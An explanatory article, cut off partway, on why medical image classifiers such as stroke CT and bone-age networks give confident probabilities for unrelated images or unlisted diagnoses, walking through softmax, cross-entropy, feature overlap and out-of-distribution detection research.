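# Why medical image classifiers give confident probabilities for images and diagnoses they were never trained on

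## How a diagnostic classifier turns any image into a probability

A diagnostic image classifier is a computer program that takes a medical image and returns a number for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Hospitals and researchers use these programs to find, for example, bleeding on head scans or pneumonia on chest radiographs. Almost all of them are now neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. During training, a computer adjusts the constants in the chain, called weights, over thousands of images that doctors have labelled, until the outputs match the labels. Each output lies between 0 and 1, and people usually read it as the probability of a disease.

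The same program also returns a score for a scan of the wrong body part, or for a scan showing a disease that isn't on its list, and that score is often close to 1. The arithmetic always produces a score, but how high it is depends on the trained weights and the particular image.

Stroke is a convenient example. About 87% of strokes are ischaemic, meaning that a blockage cuts off the blood supply and a patch of brain tissue dies. Doctors call this dead tissue an infarct. The rest are haemorrhagic, meaning that a vessel has burst. Qari and Thafar (2025), in *Brain Stroke Classification Using CT Scans with Transformer-Based Models and Explainable AI*, point out that a wrong label can be fatal, because an ischaemic stroke is treated by restoring blood flow and a haemorrhagic one by stopping the bleeding. Emergency departments usually begin with computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays to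 produce cross-sections of the head. CT takes about one minute, compared with eight to ten for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), according to Karlı, Ucan and Kaya (2026), in *StrokeCT-2C5K*. On a CT slice, fresh blood looks bright and an infarct looks dark.

Suppose a team trains a network on head CTs to give one of two answers, "stroke" or "no stroke". Real models differ mainly in how many answers they can give. Qari and Thafar's model has three (no stroke, haemorrhagic stroke and ischaemic stroke). Karlı and colleagues use four, because they separate acute from chronic ischaemic stroke. Short lists are normal in this field. *Lightweight deep learning for medical imaging using MobileNetV2-based brain pathology classification* notes that most CT studies of this type deal with a single or narrow clinical indication.

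All of these are closed-set classifiers, models that can answer only from the list of classes fixed at training. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising images from outside the list, writes the output of such a model as

$$p(y \mid \mathbf{x},\, y \in \mathcal{C})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the image, $y$ its label and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of known classes. In words, this is the probability of each label given the image *and given that the true label is on the list*. The second condition is easy to overlook. The model never checks it; whoever feeds in the image has to make sure that it holds.

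### From pixels to logits

A CT slice reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Karlı and colleagues stored their slices at 512 × 512 pixels and shrank them to 256 × 256, which leaves 65,536 pixels. Qari and Thafar shrank theirs to 224 × 224 and copied the single grey channel into three, because their networks had been pretrained on colour photographs and required red, green and blue channels. That makes 150,528 numbers per slice.

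A network accepts only an array of the size it was designed for, and a knee radiograph or a holiday photograph would normally be a different size. Resizing makes either one acceptable as input. Software that shrinks a head CT to 256 × 256 can do the same to any other picture, and the resulting arrays have the same shape.

The longest part of the network, the encoder, turns this grid into a much shorter list of numbers called features. Early layers pick up edges, local changes of brightness and texture; deeper layers combine these into larger patterns. In the networks that Karlı and colleagues trained, the encoder ends in a stack of small maps, one for each feature, and a step called global average pooling replaces every map by its mean:

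$$h_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} F_c(i,j)$$

Here $F_c$ is the map for feature $c$, with height $H$ and width $W$. After this step, each feature is a single number that doesn't record where in the picture the pattern lay. The model learns its features during training, rather than having them picked by hand, and ends up with whichever ones help to separate the listed classes.

One more layer computes a logit for each class, which is the raw, unbounded number that the network later turns into a probability. In the notation of *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the features form a vector $\mathbf{h}$ and the logits are

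$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

so that the logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the features, with its own set of weights and its own constant $b_k$. A textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, shows the same operation in miniature. Its image has only four pixels and its classifier three classes, and it skips the encoder, so each logit is the four pixel values times four weights, plus a constant:

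$$z_1 = b_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_{1i}\,x_i$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the pixel values and $w_{1i}$ is the first class's weight for pixel $i$. Two more equations of the same form give the other two logits, so the whole classifier consists of twelve weights and three constants. It produces three logits for any four numbers, whether or not they came from a picture. A clinical network has millions of weights and some non-linear steps between its layers, but it also produces logits for any pixel values it receives.

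### From logits to a score

Logits can be negative or larger than 1, so they cannot serve as probabilities yet. When the classes compete and only one can be right, the usual conversion is the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, whatever the sign of the logit, and the division makes the results sum to 1. Take a three-class version of the stroke model, and an image for which the last layer gives logits of 1.2 for infarct, 0.3 for haemorrhage and 4.1 for normal:

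| Class | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.05 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| Normal | 4.1 | 60.34 | 0.93 |
| Sum | | 65.01 | 1.00 |

The model classifies the image as "normal" with a confidence of 0.93, where confidence is the probability assigned to the predicted class. The logit for normal is 2.9 higher than the logit for infarct, and the exponential turns that difference into a ratio of about 18 to 1 between their probabilities.

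The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −8.8, −9.7 and −5.9 but leaves the three probabilities unchanged, because the common factor $e^{-10}$ cancels between the numerator and denominator. Shah (2026) observes in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a study of apple-leaf diseases, that softmax normalises away the absolute size of the logits. An image whose features match none of the classes well may therefore get the same probabilities as an image that matches "normal" very well and the others moderately, even though their logits differ.

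For a single yes/no question one logit is enough, and the sigmoid function converts it:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns a logit of 0 into 0.50, a logit of 2 into 0.88 and a logit of −3 into 0.05. With two classes whose logits are $a$ and $b$, softmax gives the first class a probability of $e^{a}/(e^{a}+e^{b})$, which equals $\sigma(a-b)$ after dividing top and bottom by $e^{a}$. The "stroke" or "no stroke" model can therefore express the same probabilities with either function. For such a model, confidence means the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so a stroke score of 0.05 amounts to 95% confidence in "no stroke".

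A model that reports several findings at once can also use sigmoid outputs, one for each finding, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. The scores for haemorrhage and infarct can both be high, as they should be when a patient has both, or both can be low.

### What training rewards

Before training the weights are of no use for stroke, and the scores mean nothing. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how bad an output was. The standard loss for classifiers, and the one that Karlı and colleagues used, is cross-entropy:

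$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k$$

The label $y_k$ is 1 for the class the doctors chose and 0 for the others, so only one term remains and the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the chosen class. If an image shows a haemorrhage and the network gives haemorrhage a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, at 0.1 it is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61.

Cross-entropy loss is deliberately steep when the network gives a low probability to a case that is in fact positive. Lecture notes from Willamette University explain that an output of 0.01 for such a case is a much more serious error than an output of 0.1, yet the older squared-error loss hardly distinguishes them (0.98 against 0.81), while cross-entropy doubles the penalty between 0.1 and 0.01. The same notes show that, for a sigmoid output, the signal passed back through the network to correct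 the weights is the target minus the output. With a target of 1 and an output of 0.93, that signal is 0.07. It shrinks as the output approaches 1 but never disappears, since a finite logit cannot produce a probability of exactly 1. Training therefore keeps rewarding wider gaps between the logits even on images that the network already classifies correctly.

But the formula scores an image only against a label on the list. Karlı and colleagues trained on 4,000 head CT slices, 1,000 for each of their four classes, and passed through the whole set 40 times. Every slice had one of the four labels, so training never rewarded the network for spreading its probability across the classes when an image fitted none of them. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes the effect in geometric terms. Cross-entropy pushes the probability of the labelled class towards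 1, whether the image lies close to typical examples of that class or far from typical examples of every class. It offers no "none of the above" option, and the paper concludes that adding one requires changing the objective.

The loss also doesn't depend on which features the network uses to separate the classes. Xu, Yao and Qian (2026), in *Robust slice-level stroke classification in non-contrast head CT via structural consistency regularization*, warn that a stroke network may rely on the edge of the skull, or on textures that come from a particular scanner, and then make confident errors. This could have happened with the four-class dataset, because all of its chronic ischaemic slices came from one hospital and all of its other slices from a second hospital with different scanners. Every network in the study classified all 100 chronic slices in the test set correctly. Chronic strokes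 may be easy to recognise, but a network could have got the same result, with an equally low cross-entropy, by telling the hospitals apart. Karlı and colleagues caution against taking the result as evidence that the networks would reliably recognise chronic lesions in broader groups of patients.

The usual test of accuracy has the same gap. In the closed-set scenario, as *SmoothOperator* defines it, every test image's label comes from the training categories. The best four-class network reached 98.00% accuracy on its test set, or 10 errors in 500 slices. (The team divided the data by slice, not by patient, so neighbouring slices from one examination could be in both the training and test sets, which probably inflated the figure.) The test set excluded images outside the four classes, such as a fractured skull or a knee, so errors on them could not lower that percentage.

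### Why a number must come out

Suppose someone sends a knee radiograph to the stroke model. The software resizes it to 256 × 256 pixels, and the encoder computes features from it. Their values may be unlike any that a head CT has produced, but they are still numbers. The last layer takes their weighted sums to produce logits, and softmax or the sigmoid converts the logits into values between 0 and 1. No step in this calculation can fail because of what the image shows, although a corrupt file might stop it.

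Softmax also sets a minimum for the winning score. The $K$ probabilities sum to 1. If every one of them were smaller than $1/K$, their sum would be smaller than 1, which is impossible, so the largest must be at least $1/K$:

$$\max_k p_k \ge \frac{1}{K}$$

The most probable class gets a probability of at least 0.25 with four classes, 0.33 with three, and 0.50 with two. The "stroke" or "no stroke" model therefore always reports at least 50% confidence in its answer, whether the image is a head CT or a photograph of flowers.

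This bound is weak, however. With two classes, it guarantees only that the higher probability is at least 0.50, which doesn't explain a score of 0.97 for an image of a knee. The form of the output forces the classifier to give an answer, but a high probability requires one logit to be much larger than the others, and that depends on the weights and the image.

A person may sometimes reasonably read a nearly even split, such as 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, as "I cannot tell". But the same split can come from an image that doesn't belong or from a proper head CT with faint, ambiguous signs, for which the three classes really are the candidates. The output has no separate value for "this picture does not belong here". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes traditional classification as a method that has to put every test case into one of the trained classes. To refuse an image,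 the system needs an added part, which can be a further output, a second score beside the class probabilities, or a check in the software around the network.

### Low scores and the "normal" class

Independent sigmoid outputs seem to avoid this problem because they don't have to sum to 1. Shah replaced the softmax in his apple-leaf network with five separate sigmoids for this reason, and noted that all five scores can then fall below the decision threshold. Because "healthy" was one of the five classes, a healthy leaf should score high on that class, so five low scores would suggest that the image is not an apple leaf of any listed type.

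Radiology models that report findings often lack this feature. Imagine a head CT model with one sigmoid each for haemorrhage, infarct and tumour. If the logits are −3.0, −2.5 and −4.0, the scores are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.02. A healthy brain should produce scores like these, so the model's users will read them as "nothing found". But an image of a knee could produce the same scores, which would be a false all-clear rather than a false diagnosis.

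Adding a "normal" class does not solve the problem, because the model learns that class only from the images it was trained on. Karlı and colleagues define theirs as normal CT with no radiological evidence of stroke, and filled it with 2,000 slices from 850 patients. In Qari and Thafar's data, the class is called "no stroke" and consists of normal brain scans. A knee, or a head with a broken skull and no stroke, also fits the description "no stroke", but the weights for that class were learned from normal brains. Whether a knee is classified as "no stroke" or "haemorrhage" depends on which weighted sum is largest, and neither result indicates that the image is unsuitable. The 0.93 for "normal" in the worked example could have come from a healthy head or from something the model has no class for.

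Some developers add a class for everything else. Karlı and colleagues cite a brain CT model by Chen and colleagues with the classes normal, acute or subacute haemorrhage, acute infarction and "other findings". This helps with the findings included in the fourth class, but the model still has to learn that class from examples that someone must collect. Shah tried the equivalent for leaves, adding a sixth output trained on 1,600 pictures of unrelated things. This approach assumes that the developer knows beforehand what kind of unrelated images will turn up and has labelled examples of them, an assumption Shah calls strong and operationally demanding.

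### Three kinds of unfamiliar image

Researchers call an image in-distribution when it matches the training data in its kind of patient, scanner, view and diagnosis, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) defines the distribution as the joint probability distribution of images and labels from which the training pairs are sampled. For the stroke model, a knee radiograph is OOD because it is a different kind of image, and a scan of a fractured skull is OOD because the training data did not include that diagnosis.

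In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which they sorted into three kinds: images unrelated to the task, images of the right sort that were badly acquired or prepared, and proper images of a condition missing from the training data. For a classifier, the third kind means an unlisted diagnosis. Other researchers use nearly the same categories under other names. Hong and colleagues call them contextual, covariate and semantic shift. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) call them far-OOD, covariate-shifted in-distribution and near-OOD in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of test collections for medical images.

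| Kind of input | Examples for a chest radiograph model, from Cao and colleagues | Examples for the stroke model | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image | MRI scan, wrist radiograph | Brain MRI slice, knee radiograph | Contextual shift, far-OOD |
| Badly acquired or prepared image | Blur, poor contrast, side view in place of frontal view | Blurred slice, wrong brightness settings | Covariate shift, covariate-shifted in-distribution |
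| Unlisted diagnosis | A disease absent from the training data | Skull fracture | Semantic shift, near-OOD |

Researchers disagree about where to draw the lines between these categories. Hong and colleagues describe a model that distinguishes two lung conditions on chest radiographs and is given either a low-contrast radiograph or a CT slice of the same disease. The correct label is the same for both, so the scheme researchers developed for everyday photographs would class both as covariate shift. Hong and colleagues object that the low-contrast radiograph still looks familiar enough for the model to classify it correctly, whereas the model's prediction for the CT slice is meaningless. They therefore class the slice as an unrelated image. Gutbrod and colleagues prefer to keep the older scheme and adjust it. For a network that reads MRI scans for Alzheimer's disease, they class CT scans of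 the same people as near-OOD.

Their Alzheimer's collection also shows that an image is OOD only with respect to a particular model's training data. The network in that collection chooses between Alzheimer's disease and normal cognition, and its near-OOD images include brain scans with stroke lesions. Stroke is therefore an unlisted diagnosis for that network, although it is the only disease among the outputs of the model in the running example.

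A forced answer is more useful in some of these cases than in others. With a blurred head CT, the correct answer is still on the list, and the model may well choose it. For a knee radiograph, no answer on the list is useful. The skull fracture is the awkward case, because the image is exactly the kind the model was meant for (a correctly taken head CT of a patient in an emergency department), but the diagnosis isn't on the list.

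### A bone-age network and photographs of flowers

The plainest demonstration of the forced answer is *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?* (2021), in which Yi, Arun and colleagues tested a public web application. The application estimates a child's bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity, from a radiograph of the left hand. Its network was trained on 12,612 such radiographs and won the 2017 challenge of the Radiological Society of North America, where its estimates differed from the radiologists' by little more than four months on average.

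Yi and colleagues gave a bone-age application 50 images in each of eight categories. Only one category, children's left hands, was suitable. The others were elbow radiographs, chest radiographs, street numbers, human faces, flowers, cars and houses. The application returned an age for all 400 images and gave no warning.

The analysis took about 1.1 seconds per image in every category. Yi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network has no more difficulty with an absurd input. The mechanism supports their interpretation, because the application resizes each picture to 500 × 500 pixels before the analysis, and the network then performs the same multiplications for a flower as for a hand.

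They also checked whether the answers might be right by luck, since an elbow also contains growing bone. For 50 children with elbow radiographs, the predicted bone age averaged 5.2 years (range 1.1 to 9.3), while their real age averaged 10.3. For another 50 chest radiographs, from children aged one to five, the predictions averaged 11.2 years (range 3.5 to 15.3), and 49 of the 50 were above five. They used chronological age in place of bone age because no hand radiographs of these children were available. All the predictions were believable ages for a child, so a reader who saw only the result would have no reason to suspect the image.

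The bone-age network in this study predicts a quantity rather than choosing from a list, so it has no softmax and reports no confidence. The experiment therefore shows that the network produces an answer for any image, but it cannot show that a classifier would have assigned its answer a probability of 95%. Yi and colleagues also tested only one application, and they mention a commercial version of the same product that may have had a mechanism for rejecting unsuitable images.

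*Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (2022) describes BoneXpert, a bone-age program designed to recognise and reject images outside its limits. The paper reports that this kept large errors very rare while the program rejected no more than 0.4% of images. However, checking that an image shows the right body part would not be enough to ensure a reliable prediction. In November 2022, University of Maryland researchers presented a test of a leading bone-age algorithm, possibly BoneXpert, on altered hand radiographs. According to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), the algorithm performed well on images from an outside source, but simple transformations of the kind that occur in ordinary practice made its predictions inconsistent, with clinically significant errors.

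## Why the score is often high for an unfamiliar image

A classifier has to divide its confidence among the classes it was trained on, but its top score doesn't have to be high. A three-class stroke model's top score can be anywhere from 0.33 upwards, and networks do return moderate scores for some unfamiliar images. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%. A network trained on 100 classes of small colour photographs averaged 56% on photographs of scenes.

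Confidence depends on the margin, the amount by which the largest logit exceeds the others. With two classes, a confidence of 0.95 requires a margin of 2.94. The same margin gives less confidence when there are more classes, because each extra class takes a share of the total probability. If all the losing classes have equal logits, a margin of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 with two classes, 0.95 with four, and only 0.05 with a thousand. Stroke classifiers have few classes, so a modest margin gives a confidence close to 1. An image of a knee could produce such a margin in several ways.

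### What the softmax discards

Softmax uses only the differences between the logits, so it ignores their overall level. Suppose a knee radiograph gives logits of −4.8 for infarct, −5.7 for haemorrhage and −1.9 for normal, each 6 lower than in the earlier worked example. Three negative logits might indicate that the image resembles none of the classes, but softmax discards this information, and the model classifies the knee as "normal" with the same confidence as before, 0.93.

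Cross-entropy uses only the probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits either. For a given image, the loss changes with the logit of class $k$ at a rate of $p_k - y_k$, and these rates sum to zero over the classes. Raising or lowering all the logits of an image together therefore doesn't change the loss, and training doesn't teach the network to lower them for an image that fits no class.

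In practice, the overall level of the logits may hardly change. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) started their network with small weights and kept shrinking them during training. As a result, the weights connecting any one feature to the different classes added up to almost zero. The average logit was therefore nearly the same for every image, so a drop of 6 in every logit would have been very unusual. The largest logit did vary, and it tended to be lower for unfamiliar objects.

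Dietterich and Guyer also checked how much of that signal the softmax loses. They compared how well the largest logit and the largest softmax probability pick out unfamiliar images, using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest logit did better in all five comparisons, but the gaps were small, ranging from 0.883 against 0.878 to 0.818 against 0.785. Using the logit recovers what the softmax discards but helps only a little, so most of the difficulty must arise earlier in the network.

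The softmax also compresses large differences between logits, so two very different sets of logits can give almost the same top probability. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) compares two photographs that a 100-class network classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network was right about the first, but it ranked the true class of the second only 27th. The logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials was 32.49 for the first photograph and 14.08 for the second. Both photographs came from the network's own dataset, so the example doesn't involve unfamiliar images.

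### Features that fit the wrong image

The classifier reduces an image's pixel values to far fewer features, so many different images must have similar features. Training keeps the differences that separate the listed classes, but it does not encourage a feature that separates heads from knees, because every training image showed a head.

Haemorrhages are bright on CT, so a stroke model might rely on a feature for compact bright regions with a sharp border. A kneecap on a radiograph might activate the same feature. If the other features also fell within the usual range, the last layer would receive roughly the same numbers as for a haemorrhage and return roughly the same confidence. Researchers call this feature overlap. No later step that uses only these features can distinguish the two images, because the encoder has discarded the information that separates them.

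Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, tried to measure how much overlap matters. They trained a convolutional network on one of five image collections (digits, clothing, house numbers and two sets of small photographs) and used the other four as unfamiliar images. They repeated this for each collection. Then they worked out where the errors came from:

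- The spread of the softmax probabilities separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.884.
- A statistical model of where the training images lay in feature space raised the AUROC to 0.926. Pearce and colleagues attribute this gain of 0.042 mostly to extrapolation, in which an unfamiliar image lands outside the training clusters but in a region where the softmax is confident.
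- They attribute the remaining gap of 0.074 to feature overlap, since even a good map of the training clusters cannot separate images that land inside them.

On average, overlap caused larger losses than extrapolation, which Pearce and colleagues believe runs against common intuition in the field. But the balance varied a lot between networks. The clothing network lost 0.097 to extrapolation and 0.015 to overlap, while the network with 100 photographic classes lost 0.020 to extrapolation and 0.175 to overlap.

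The division is an estimate. Some of the first loss comes from ambiguity between the training classes, and the second includes any error in how the statistical model describes the clusters. The result also depends on which unfamiliar images are used. Dietterich and Guyer used a related feature-space method to pick out classes they had held back from the same photo collection, which is a harder test than using unrelated datasets. The method reached an AUROC of 0.597, compared with 0.883 for the largest logit. An unlisted diagnosis on a head CT is more like their held-back classes than like a picture of clothing given to a digit reader.

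Unfamiliar images can get high scores because training sets no target for them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) found that an ordinary network trained on photographs from ten classes had an average confidence of 0.825 on noise images. They then trained another network on the same photographs plus noise images, training it to give every class equal probability when the input was noise. Its average confidence on noise was 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and its error rate on photographs was the same as the first network's, 8.87%.

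The new target had an uneven effect on images that were neither noise nor training photographs. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.327, but on photographs of other kinds of object it barely changed, from 0.764 to 0.761. The ordinary network was therefore confident in noise because of what its training had left out, not because softmax made this unavoidable. Adding one kind of unfamiliar image to the training did not reliably lower confidence on other kinds.

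### Extrapolation beyond the training data

A network can also be confident about an image whose features look nothing like those of the training images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that, under certain conditions, this must happen in networks built from linear steps and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their result also covers the usual pooling steps and the leaky variant of ReLU.

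Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within region $l$ the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

Each row of the matrix $V^l$ belongs to one class. The theorem assumes that no region has a $V^l$ with two identical rows. Then for almost any input $x$, and any $\epsilon > 0$ however small, there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

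$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1-\epsilon$$

Multiplying every pixel value by a large enough $\alpha$ brings the network's confidence as close to 1 as you like. The condition that no two rows are identical is mild. If two rows were identical, the difference between two classes' logits would be constant throughout a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network with that property.

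The proof follows the input as $\alpha$ increases. The scaled input moves outwards from zero along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and later return to it. Because there are finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is that class's row and the angle brackets stand for a weighted sum of the pixel values. The class with the largest weighted sum, $k^*$, leads any other class $r$ by

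$$\alpha\,\langle v_{k^*}-v_r,\; x\rangle + (a_{k^*}-a_r)$$

The first term grows without limit while the second stays fixed, so the leading class's margin over every other class also grows without limit and its softmax probability tends to 1. "Almost any" excludes inputs where two classes tie for the largest weighted sum.

In a classifier with two classes and no constant terms, if an image gives a margin of 3, doubling its pixel values raises the margin to 6 and tripling them raises it to 9. The confidence rises from 0.953 to 0.9975 and then to 0.9999, although the picture has only become brighter.

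This behaviour comes from the type of network. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the input's distance from stored training examples, gives each of $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$ when the input is far from all of those examples.

The theorem doesn't directly explain a high score for a knee image, because it needs inputs of unlimited size and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a limitation Hein and colleagues acknowledge. When they scaled noise images until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, the median factor was 1.5 for the digit network but between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on colour images. At a factor of 8, seven out of eight values in a uniform noise image exceed the maximum.

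They then reduced all values above 1 to 1, which made the results valid images again. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence in 98.7% to 99.9% of cases. In a separate experiment, they started from noise and changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 in whichever direction raised the confidence. The average confidence reached 1.000 for all four networks. Some valid images are therefore meaningless but still classified with near-certainty by these networks. However, the researchers had to create these images deliberately, and a hospital doesn't search for the worst possible input. A resized knee radiograph has the same range of brightness as a head CT and isn't further from zero in the sense the theorem requires.

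Pearce and colleagues argue that the familiar two-dimensional diagrams, in which confidence keeps rising as inputs move outwards from zero, are misleading. Moving outwards is the obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions, but the obvious outliers among images are pictures of things the classifier wasn't trained on.

The theorem also does not apply to many current networks. Transformers, which Qari and Thafar used for their stroke model, contain steps that are not piecewise linear, such as layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales an image's features to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If this is the last step before the logits, a vector of $H$ features always has length $\sqrt{H}$ (before a learned adjustment), so brightening the image cannot lengthen it. The margin between two classes is then at most $\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert\sqrt{H}$, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are their weights.

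Layer normalisation rules out the route described by the theorem, but the limit it sets may still allow a high score. With 768 features, $\sqrt{H}$ is about 27.7, so two weight vectors only 0.3 apart allow a margin of 8.3 and a confidence of 0.9998. The digit network that gave noise 91% confidence wasn't a ReLU network either, because Hendrycks and Gimpel used a smooth function called GELU.

### Falling back on "no disease"

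A score can be high without a wide margin between competing features. For example, a model with a single yes/no finding adds a constant $b$, called the bias term, to the weighted sum of the features.

If an image activates almost none of the features, the sum is close to zero and the logit is close to the bias term $b$, so the score depends mainly on $b$.

To see what value the bias might take, suppose that 5% of the training cases have the disease and that the model has no useful features at all, so it must give every case the same score. Cross-entropy is lowest when that score equals the proportion of positive cases, 0.05. The corresponding logit is

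$$b = \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx -2.94$$

A reader will take the output of 0.05 to mean 95% confidence in "no disease". The table gives the same calculation for other proportions.

| Positive training cases | Bias term | Score with no active features | How it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | Undecided |
| 20% | −1.39 | 0.20 | 80% confident in "no disease" |
| 5% | −2.94 | 0.05 | 95% confident in "no disease" |
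| 1% | −4.60 | 0.01 | 99% confident in "no disease" |

When an image's features contribute nothing to the output, a classifier that misses a disease gives a higher probability that the disease is absent the rarer it was in the training data. This also happens with a softmax, whose output repeats the class proportions if its bias terms match them.

This example is idealised. In a real model, training adjusts the bias together with the other weights, and the bias need not match the proportion of positive cases, because ordinary training images do activate features. Many developers also balance their classes. With the four equal classes that Karlı and colleagues used, a model that fell back on the class proportions would give each class 0.25, which is visibly undecided. But Akhavan Attar and colleagues offer some support for the direction of the effect. They point out that softmax scores mix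 the evidence in an image with the class frequencies learned in training, and that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be more confident about common classes.

Unfamiliar images activate fewer features, at least in the photographs that Dietterich and Guyer studied. They trained a network on six of the ten classes in a standard collection and counted how many features exceeded a fixed strength. Images from the six known classes had about 10 such features on average, and images from the four classes left out had about 6. Since unfamiliar images still activate some features, the bias term is only part of their logit.

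### Lower on average, but often still high

Fewer active features can raise or lower confidence, depending on the output. They can make a yes/no model trained on a rare disease more confident in "no", but they usually narrow the margin in a softmax over balanced classes. Plenty of evidence shows that confidence tends to fall for unfamiliar images, and this narrowing is the main reason.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf report the average confidence of ordinarily trained networks on familiar and unfamiliar images:

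| Network trained on | Test images | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Other digits | 0.991 | |
| | Clothing | 0.654 | 0.972 |
| | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.883 |
| Ten photographic classes | Same classes | 0.949 | |
| | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| | Other photographic classes | 0.764 | 0.856 |
| 100 photographic classes | Same classes | 0.751 | |
| | House numbers | 0.570 | 0.710 |

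In every case the unfamiliar images scored lower on average than the familiar ones. But the ten-class network gave house numbers an average score of 0.800, higher than the 100-class network gave images it had been trained to recognise. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar pattern. Their digit network gave typeset letters an average confidence of 92%, but the AUROC for separating letters from real digits was still 0.85 because the digits usually scored even higher. A warning threshold set for that particular network can use this difference, but a doctor who sees only "92%" can't tell how it compares with the network's usual scores.

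Dietterich and Guyer's "familiarity hypothesis" is that a classifier's scores fall on unfamiliar images because familiar features are missing, not because the network has detected anything new. To test this, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and showed it 857 images of other kinds, such as cats and buses. They also blurred the objects in familiar images to find out which features depended on the object rather than the background.

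Most of the drop in the largest logit came from the absence of features that normally respond to a familiar object and add to its class's logit. For the image with the lowest score, these missing features accounted for 6.2 of a total drop of about 7.5. If the hypothesis is right, hiding a familiar object should also cause a false alarm. Blurring the familiar objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing.

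Dietterich and Guyer also worry about the opposite error, in which an unfamiliar object goes unnoticed because the image also contains a familiar one. The familiar object activates its usual features, which keeps the largest logit high. A head CT with an unlisted diagnosis is such an image, because most of it shows an ordinary head.

Pearce and colleagues give a geometric account of the same fall in confidence. They treat the features as an arrow $\mathbf{h}$. Its length shows how strongly the image activates the trained features, and its direction shows in what combination. In the idealised case where the classes' weight arrows have length 1, point as far apart as possible and have no bias terms, they approximate the confidence as

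$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\!\left[-\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)\right]}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the features and the nearest class's weights. Take three classes, a length of 4 and a cosine of 0.95. The confidence is 0.994. If an unfamiliar image halves the length and reduces the cosine to 0.5, the confidence falls to 0.79. The direction of change is right, but 0.79 still looks like a fairly firm answer.

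The even spacing of the classes affects how well a network separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In one experiment, Pearce and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network to recognise three digits. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy on digits, but only evenly spaced weights, and weights the network could adjust freely, separated digits from clothing well. High accuracy on the listed classes therefore did not predict how the network would score other images.

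Pearce and colleagues also gave a digit network about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all contained recognisable traces of digits. For that network, extreme confidence generally required some resemblance to the training images, which is evidence that it does not score unfamiliar images arbitrarily. However, they note that they studied unrelated datasets with little ambiguity between the training classes, and that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar image.

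### What pretraining and transformers change

Many medical classifiers start from a pretrained backbone, an encoder that has already learned to recognise a wide range of everyday photographs. Because it has learned to separate many more kinds of object, it may keep differences that a network trained only on head CTs would discard. Dietterich and Guyer tested a related idea by adding 80 classes to the training of a ten-class network, then excluding those classes when scoring images for familiarity. The AUROC for detecting new objects rose from 0.757 to 0.886.

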